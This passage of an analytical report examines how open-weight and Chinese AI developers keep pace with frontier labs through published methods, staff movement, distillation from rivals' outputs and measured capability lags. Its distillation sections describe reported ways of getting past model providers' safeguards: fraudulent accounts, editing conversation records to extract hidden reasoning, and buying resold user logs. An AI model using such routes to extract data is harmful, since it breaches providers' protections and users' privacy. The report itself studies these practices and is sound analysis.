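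After that, Muon became common. The US company Arcee used it to train a 400-billion-parameter open-weight model (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). DeepSeek adopted it for V4 in April 2026, 18 months after Muon first appeared in the speedrun.

The delays in the table get shorter over time, but five methods are too few to establish a trend. The methods also differ in how easily a developer can add them. Muon and mixture of experts normally require training a new model from scratch, so a company that has just finished a flagship model has to wait for the next one to use them. A developer can add sparse attention to a finished base model with a little more training.

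A bigger limitation is that none of the five methods came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Four came from DeepSeek and one from a public contest, so the table mostly shows followers learning from each other. The best records of transfers from leaders are from the years when leaders still published their methods. In May 2023, Google researchers described grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting several attention heads share keys and values. Meta used it in the largest Llama 2 model two months later.

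### What adopting a method involves

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on Z.ai's February 2026 flagship model, shows that published methods don't always work well together. Z.ai wanted to use both MLA and Muon. In its tests, a model with MLA scored 48.9 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while one with grouped-query attention scored 53.3. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the MLA model scored 33.5 and the other scored 38.5.

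Z.ai fixed this by applying Muon to each attention head separately instead of to all the heads at once, which raised the MLA model's scores to 51.8 and 36.7. Z.ai says the result matches grouped-query attention, though the scores are still slightly lower on both tests. Z.ai also cut the number of attention heads by a third, because DeepSeek had chosen a number that suited the H800 but not other chips.

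Five months later, Kimi (2026) announced that Moonshot's K3 used "Per-Head Muon", which also optimizes attention heads separately. Moonshot didn't say in the announcement whether it took the idea from Z.ai or developed it independently. Similar methods in two models don't prove copying, even when one company published first.

Sparse attention was much easier to adopt. DeepSeek's version adds a small component that selects which earlier tokens each token draws on. According to *GLM-5*, this cuts attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for long texts.

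Most of the work went into comparing it with the alternatives. Z.ai tested four other ways to make attention cheaper on a 9-billion-parameter model, training each on 190 billion tokens. The simplest lost 30 points on a test with 128,000-token texts, and even the best lost more than 5 points. The approximate compute follows from the 6 × N × D rule:

| Step | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek adapts V3.2 to sparse attention (944 billion tokens) | 2.1 × 10²³ |
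| Z.ai tests four alternatives | 4.1 × 10²² |
| Z.ai adapts GLM-5 to sparse attention (20 billion tokens) | 4.8 × 10²¹ |

Z.ai adapted its model with about a fortieth of the compute DeepSeek used. Including tests of alternatives, Z.ai used about a fifth as much compute as DeepSeek, and less than 1 percent of the amount used to pre-train GLM-5. DeepSeek may have trained for longer than necessary, and neither figure includes unpublished trials. Still, this is a clear case of a follower adopting a method with much less compute than the leader used.

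### Methods also flow back

DeepSeek invented four of the five methods in the first table, but it also borrows from others. Besides Muon, *DeepSeek-V4* uses hash routing, a 2021 method that assigns tokens to experts by a fixed rule, and hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance proposed. In a standard Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole model. Hyper-connections replace that total with several parallel streams and let the model learn how to mix them.

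DeepSeek found that stacking many such layers often made training unstable. It solved this by requiring the numbers in each mixing table to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1, which stops repeated mixing from amplifying the signal. As with Z.ai's use of MLA, the published idea needed further research before it worked in a flagship model.

Companies sometimes improve the methods they borrow. Z.ai changed DeepSeek's multi-token prediction by training three prediction layers that share the same parameters. In Z.ai's own test, the main model then accepted an average of 2.76 tokens at a time, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V4, released two months later, still used the original version.

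Moonshot says K3's "overall scaling efficiency" is about 2.5 times that of K2, released a year earlier, and attributes the gain to new attention and layer designs, more experts and better data. It doesn't define the measure or separate borrowed methods from its own. The figure is close to the lower estimates of yearly progress in efficiency. Moonshot also contributed code for running K3's new attention design to vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, so other developers don't have to write it themselves.

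Closed laboratories can use all of these methods too. In one well-documented early case, a Chinese company introduced rotary encoding in 2021, and Google used it in its closed PaLM model in 2022. Today's leading companies reveal too little about their designs for outsiders to say how many of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's methods they use. Epoch AI notes that these companies still follow the academic literature, so it would be surprising if they had ignored a method as widely used as Muon.

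### The compute behind 36 innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper behind each one. Nine of the innovations needed almost no compute. Most of these are ways to do the same calculation more efficiently across many chips, which engineers can check without training a whole model.

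Adding up the other 27 gives about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Innovations | Number | Compute in the published experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Used in V3, from other developers | 12 | 5.7 × 10²³ |
| Used in V3, from DeepSeek | 5 | 5.4 × 10²³ |
| Used only in Llama 3 | 19 | 3.8 × 10²³ |

The total is less than half of V3's pre-training compute and would cost about $2.4 million at V3's rate. DeepSeek took 12 of V3's 17 innovations from other developers, but it used almost as much compute on its own five as those developers had used on the 12.

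Two of DeepSeek's five are new versions or tests of borrowed methods. OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP in 2022 to develop fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text. DeepSeek later used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to validate it. For multi-token prediction, Meta's researchers used 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP and DeepSeek used 1.7 × 10²³. In these two cases, at least, the follower used about as much compute as the inventor.

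The published experiments probably account for a small part of the cost of developing these innovations. Barnett's figures leave out failures, early trials and later tests at larger scale. Lambert guesses that the experiments behind V3 alone cost $11 million to $22 million, five to nine times the cost of the published experiments for all 36 innovations. A follower that reads a paper avoids many of the failures, so the benefit of publication may be much larger than the table shows.

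Barnett mainly asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under strict limits on compute. They could have developed about half under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and also about half under a hardware cap equal to eight H100 chips. Renting eight H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $140,000 a year. Barnett thinks these results overstate the effect of caps, since researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. On this evidence, he expects US export controls to do little to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

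That conclusion is stronger for older methods than for recent ones. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Eight of the 36 date from 2024, and none of those eight would have fit under the GPT-2 cap. Their median compute is about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4 percent of V3's pre-training compute. DeepSeek could run many experiments of that size, but most universities couldn't. If the trend continues, the median will reach about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

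The catalogue suggests that followers rarely lack the compute to use a published method, and that compute is not yet a serious obstacle to their inventing new ones. However, it covers only pre-training methods that developers of open-weight models have disclosed. Methods that OpenAI or Anthropic developed and kept secret may have needed much more compute.

### What staff carry with them

Public records show who changed employers, but seldom which methods they brought with them. For example, two researchers who had worked on Meta's LLaMA and one from Google DeepMind founded Mistral in 2023, and within months the company released a strong open-weight model, Mistral 7B. The founders' experience very probably helped. But Mistral 7B used grouped-query attention, which Google had already published, so the model's design doesn't show that anyone brought over a secret method.

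Tencent, which publishes open-weight models, named former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu its chief AI scientist in December 2025. He had worked on AI agents and presumably knew a lot about how OpenAI trains them. No public evidence shows that he passed on any confidential method, but general knowledge of which approaches tend to work could be valuable even without confidential details.

Researchers also move to the leaders. Keller Jordan, who introduced Muon, joined OpenAI soon afterwards. Pay is probably one reason. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there, which limits how much knowledge researchers bring back to China.

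People can pass on methods without changing jobs. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley custom of employees chatting with friends at other companies about their models' latest technical secrets. This account is based on an insider's impression rather than measurement. If it's accurate, the custom mainly benefits other companies in the same area, which include most of the leaders. Lambert thinks Chinese developers gain more by openly building on each other's published work, because new standards spread faster that way.

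Court cases provide better evidence of what people took, but the best-known ones don't show a training method reaching an open-weight developer. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets while he was involved with two Chinese technology companies. The files he stole described Google's AI chips and the systems that run its data centers. They could help someone build a large computing cluster, but the verdict doesn't show that any company used them to train a better model.

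In 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI, accusing it of recruiting xAI staff to obtain the company's secrets. OpenAI denied this. Both companies develop leading closed models, so even if the allegations were true, the case would provide little evidence about open-weight followers.

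The lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that such transfers are rare. California law makes most non-compete agreements unenforceable, so researchers there can join a rival immediately. They must still protect their former employer's trade secrets, but that employer can hardly detect when they use their knowledge that some approach failed.

### Rebuilding from hints

A follower can sometimes rebuild a method after learning only that it works. When OpenAI announced o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length, and that results improved with more training and more thinking time. It hid the model's full reasoning and didn't publish the training method. Other companies still released reasoning models within months:

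| Model | Developer | Time after o1-preview | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 10 weeks | Closed |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 11 weeks | Open |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 14 weeks | Closed |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 19 weeks | Open |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 weeks | Closed |

The first two were previews. R1 was the first open-weight model to come close to o1 on many tests. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total and guesses that o1 took ten times as much, assuming OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

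Release dates can make the delay between labs look longer or shorter than it was. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic rebuilt the method about two weeks after the announcement, although its first reasoning model came out more than five months later. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the delay between the first working version at OpenAI and the first at DeepSeek could be longer than the table shows.

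Not all of this work was replication, since DeepSeek had published GRPO and used it to improve mathematical reasoning seven months before o1 appeared. DeepSeek may mainly have learned from the announcement that a direction it was already exploring deserved far more effort. If so, a hint is most useful to followers that already do similar research, which gives them another reason to keep funding experiments.

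In an earlier case from biology, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, by a wide margin in late 2020. Outsiders knew that it used attention on sets of related protein sequences and predicted the final shape directly, but they didn't know the exact architecture, loss functions or training methods. A small academic team built its own version, RoseTTAFold, and published it in July 2021, about seven months after the contest and on the same day as DeepMind's paper.

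RoseTTAFold was a large advance for an academic group, but it was clearly less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimated from the published charts that RoseTTAFold's average score on the contest's proteins was 80.3 percent, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. The public outline of AlphaFold 2 apparently left out details that mattered a lot.

Less compute could also explain some of the difference in accuracy. Epoch AI estimates 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for RoseTTAFold and 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2. But for RoseTTAFold, Epoch seems to assume that the academics' V100 chips ran without their tensor cores, which do 16-bit arithmetic about four times as fast. If the chips did use their tensor cores, at the same utilization, RoseTTAFold would have used more compute than AlphaFold 2, and its lower accuracy would have to come from weaker methods.

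The reasoning models and RoseTTAFold are also famous successes. Nobody keeps a list of advances that followers failed to rebuild or never learned about, so these delays of two to seven months are probably shorter than average.

### What leaders keep secret

Anthropic has attributed the unusually large improvement in its Claude Mythos model to advances by human researchers but withheld the details. Outsiders know that something worked, but they know much less about what it was than they did with o1.

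The most detailed outside look at such work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data on Anthropic's models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

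The estimate is quite uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, which may not represent messier work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on data from unreleased models.

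Readers can't check much of that case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals don't know everything it knows and would benefit from finding out. This supports the view that unpublished methods are an obstacle for followers, but doesn't prove it, because a company about to sell shares to the public has many reasons to be cautious, and the redacted material included data on compute and forecasts as well as methods. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies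 give it access to their models and free use of them.

If only the leader sped up, the lag would grow substantially. Suppose the leader improves twice as fast as before while a follower continues at the old pace. Each month, the leader makes progress that takes the follower two months to match, so the lag grows by a month each month. If the leader improves at 1.4 times the old pace, the lag grows by about five months a year.

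Followers will probably speed up too, because they also use AI in their research. Kimi reports that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimizing low-level chip code. But a follower can't get from a paper the speed-up that a leader gets from running a stronger, unreleased model on far more chips. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of leaders' compute to followers' stays the same.

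## Evidence on training from rivals' outputs

Distillation could explain followers' low costs and short lags even if methods hardly spread at all. The distinction matters because a leader can restrict access to its model, but nobody can withdraw a published method. Statistical estimates that include distilled models can't separate the effect of distillation from the spread of methods. The better evidence comes from distillation experiments and from records of who trained on whose outputs.

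### Full probabilities and sampled text

As Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explains, Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In this strict version, a smaller "student" model tries to match the full probabilities of a larger "teacher":

loss = −Σ p(v) × ln q(v)

Here p(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v, q(v) is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A student that has only text learns from the one token w that the teacher actually wrote:

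loss = −ln q(w)

Suppose a sentence begins "The meeting is on" and the teacher model gives Monday a probability of 50 percent, Tuesday 30 percent and Friday 20 percent. A student model trained on the full probabilities gets all three numbers at once, while one trained on text gets a single word, perhaps "Tuesday", and needs many samples to learn the proportions. If the teacher picks words according to its probabilities, the student's loss on text equals, on average, its loss on the full probabilities. The student can therefore learn much the same things from text, but it needs more of it.

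A bigger problem for followers is that sellers of reasoning models often hide the full reasoning or show only a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 71.8 percent for training on summaries.

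Toner describes distillation as one part of a longer training process, useful mainly as a source of data.

### How much compute distillation saves

In the best-known public experiment, DeepSeek used its own models' outputs to fine-tune four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The training set had 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion in total. Epoch AI describes this as distillation from full probabilities, but DeepSeek trained on written examples, which is a looser form of distillation.

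The table gives the results on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, and on the MATH and GPQA tests. The compute figures are based on the 6 × N × D rule and the assumption that Alibaba trained each model on 18 trillion tokens, as it did with Qwen2.5-72B.

| Model | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
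| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's ability on MATH but little of it on GPQA, where random guessing would score 25 percent. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude. Distillation doesn't explain all of the MATH gain, because the two smallest students started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already specialized in mathematics.

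The largest student took about as much pre-training compute as R1 and was still worse on all three tests, but its training skipped the reinforcement learning. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on one pass through 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 620 GPU hours at the speed of V3's training, compared with the 147,000 GPU hours DeepSeek reported for R1. A follower with good examples can therefore skip almost all the compute used to teach a model to reason about such problems, but it still needs a strong base model.

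Savings on three tests may not carry over to general ability, so Epoch AI's Anson Ho also looked for models that kept about 95 percent of their teacher's performance across many areas. Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Because the models were the same size, Olmo 3 also used about a sixth of the compute. But distillation was only one part of its training process, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper bound on the compute saved by distillation.

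OpenAI's "mini" models are another example. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. Ho thinks this comparison is a bit optimistic because the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

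Ho bases his tentative guess of a several-fold but less than tenfold saving on this evidence. One example measures tokens and the other parameters, and neither measure converts neatly into the compute a follower would save. Ho also warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, and he would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Followers also can't use every kind of distillation. Meta trained some Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one, and this method takes far more data than an outsider could easily collect from a rival.

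### The accusations against DeepSeek in 2025

According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the media reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training it on OpenAI's outputs. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of this. In a report quoted by Mahmood (2026), a House committee later called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to make R1.

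In September 2025, in exchanges with the referees of its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The company acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, which include text written by other companies' AI.

Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, couldn't be completely sure that the denial was true. But other groups had repeated DeepSeek's reinforcement learning with good results, so he thought the recipe probably worked without OpenAI's examples. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning, which would have made it hard to copy. Still, the denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI, and DeepSeek hasn't published its training data.

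The US government renewed the accusation in September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies call V3's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. However, the models they list as sources for V3 and R1 include GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all came out months after V3 and R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which came out early enough to have been used, but the agencies don't say how much either contributed to the original models.

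### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It has since accused other companies, including Alibaba, in a letter to US lawmakers (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) gives another figure for Moonshot.

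| Developer | Date of accusation | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at 10,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | 28.8 million | 288 billion |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | 23 million | 230 billion |

The two Moonshot figures may overlap. Epoch AI takes its figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange from Nathan Lambert, who thought that 100 billion tokens could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. All the alleged volumes except DeepSeek's are well above the 4 billion tokens used to distill R1. They are still small compared with pre-training, as MiniMax's 130 billion tokens would be less than half a percent of the 30 trillion that Z.ai used for GLM-5.3-Flash.

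Anthropic says it traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It matched some of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If so, a follower can begin collecting data almost as soon as a leader releases a model, and most of the remaining delay comes from training.

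China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US agencies' claims as groundless and called distillation a common, neutral technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

### What is established

Some Chinese developers have trained on American models' outputs and published papers about it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for the company's smaller Qwen models.

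The large covert campaigns remain allegations. Anthropic's account is detailed, but outsiders can't inspect the logs, and the company has a commercial interest in the dispute and supports export controls. Researchers have also looked for words and phrases that a student model and its teacher both overuse. By this method, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give such evidence, partly because people have made similar suggestions about Anthropic's models and DeepSeek's.

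Even complete logs would show only how much text a follower collected, not how much its model improved. Opinions on that differ widely. The US agencies call distillation the core of Chinese companies' development strategy, and a US official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner finds strong evidence that distillation happens but thinks it is probably not the primary reason Chinese companies keep up. The experiments fit her view better, since a several-fold saving is large but doesn't make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

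### Why followers still need reinforcement learning

A student model trained on a teacher model's solutions learns from examples of good work, but unlike in reinforcement learning, its training includes few of the mistakes it would make itself. This matters most in long tasks, where an early mistake can put the student in a situation that none of the teacher's examples cover.

Lambert thinks constant distillation probably explains much of how open-weight models have kept up, but expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. Ho likewise expects followers to need their own environments where a model can practice and receive a score, and the compute to use them.

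Access to a rival's model can also save a follower research and staff time on that work, even when the follower's model never copies the rival's answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which provides the rewards for reinforcement learning. Claude was also asked to generate the tasks.

### Restrictions since the accusations

Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that new defenses have cut the data distillers collect by roughly 90 to 99 percent. According to the company, new customers of its latest models can no longer edit Claude's record of a conversation, which had been one way to extract hidden reasoning. Anthropic says it also uses software to detect and block extraction attempts, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

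A reduction of that size may still leave enough tokens to be useful. If MiniMax had collected 130 billion tokens before, it could now collect 1.3 to 13 billion. Four billion were enough to distill R1 into the Qwen models.

The US government has done less. In April it promised to share information and to explore penalties. According to Reuters, it planned in June to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. By mid-October it had neither blacklisted the developers nor issued a comprehensive policy on distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

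Uren doubts that the government could close off access anyway. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers offer it there at discounts of as much as 70 to 90 percent. They keep prices low partly by selling logs of their customers' conversations to model developers. Distillers can therefore buy ordinary users' conversations without sending any suspicious requests themselves.

### What a cutoff should do to the lag

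Suppose distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor s. Losing it raises R in the lag formula by the same factor, which lengthens the lag by

ln s / (ln g + ln c)

years. With efficiency improving tenfold and budgets growing fourfold a year, losing a threefold saving would add about 3.6 months, and losing a sixfold saving 5.8 months. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, the increases are 5.3 and 8.7 months.

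If followers rely on training from rivals' outputs, cutting off their access would make the lag grow gradually, because they keep the data they already have, and then level off. The lag should grow most in areas such as coding and software tool use, which Anthropic says the campaigns targeted. If followers' low costs came only from the spread of methods, a cutoff should hardly change the lag.

The first evidence appeared in November 2026. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Z.ai missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation. A person familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had slowed its work too. Constantin adds that Moonshot then began distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If only one or two leading developers restrict distillation,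 followers may therefore just switch to the best model they can still easily distill.

These reports suggest that distillation matters, but a delay of weeks is too short to show how much. The new US limits on overseas computing could push GLM-5.5 into 2027, so any further delay will have two possible causes. Z.ai has also found a partial substitute. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion.

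## Measured lags of open-weight models

If restrictions on distillation and chips slow followers down, measured lags should lengthen. Raschka looked back from each major open-weight release to the first closed model that had scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
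| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

These lags show no clear trend. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model overall and Ergo was the best from the United States. Ergo scored only 14 points lower, but its lag at release was nearly three times as long.

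### Ties and waiting time

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged closed models by an average of three months since January 2023. The unrounded average was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. The average capability gap was 7 ECI points.

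Epoch AI used a different method for its later figure of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it calculated the running lag of the best open-weight model, then averaged the results. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because running lags keep growing until the next open-weight release and the interval around the first figure is wide.

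Both analyses count near-ties as catching up. In the 2026 version, Epoch resampled its benchmark data many times and recalculated every score. Epoch counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 percent of the resamples. If Epoch had required a higher score than the closed model's, the average lag would have been six months.

GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0 on the ECI. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on 27 January 2026, which is within the margin of error, and its successor K2.6 scored 151.6 on 20 April. Moonshot's lag behind GPT-5 was 173 days if K2.5 counts as a tie and 256 days if it doesn't.

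The lenient rule keeps noise from hiding a real tie, but it can only shorten the measured lag. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. As a rough check, the average gap of 8 points in early 2026 equals about seven months of progress at that rate, which is closer to the strict figure than the lenient one.

Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. This lag is longer than the open-weight lag, probably partly because US companies publish weights too. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model for a few weeks in 2024.

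### The choice of benchmark

A chart that circulated on Twitter in June 2026 showed the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shrinking since mid-2024. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend and found that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. He then repeated the calculation for 18 of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks and found that the average lag was almost flat over the whole period, at just under five months.

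Coding caused much of the difference. On the coding index the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most other benchmarks it grew moderately. The 18 benchmarks include the headline index itself, so they are not 18 independent checks. But *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a post from the same month, also found no such sharp fall in the lag when it used the ECI. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro had a running lag of 93 days on Raschka's index.

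Cloutier and colleagues think any single index is a mistake, because each benchmark is useful for only a few years. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choose benchmarks for each, and time how long open-weight models took to match the era's first leading closed model:

| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
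| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

The first figure assumes a start in March 2023, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era, but they have only three data points, and the last depends on which model they chose to start the era. They chose Opus 4.5 because experts considered it the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, so starting with that model would make the drop from 8.5 months much smaller.

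A different test can also reverse the result for the same model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) used WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. Eleven months after o1-preview came out, no open-weight model, including the May 2025 version of R1, had caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models on these tasks.

### Private and unsaturated tests

Developers can prepare a model for well-known public benchmarks by training it on very similar tasks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested for this with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as closed models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's own suite, which includes non-public tests, it performed like GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

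CAISI is part of a government that competes with China in AI, but it finalized its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to make sure it was running the model correctly.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated this later open-weight model equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

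| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (hacking, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 does far worse than the closed models on PortBench, where its developer could not have prepared for the questions. But it also does badly on ExploitBench, which is public. No model is near the maximum score on either test. On the mathematics test, every model scores close to 100, so even a large difference in ability would hardly show. Some of the apparent closeness on public benchmarks therefore comes from models scoring near the maximum rather than from tuning.

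### Cyber capabilities

Several groups measure lags in hacking ability separately because of its risks. The most detailed account is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

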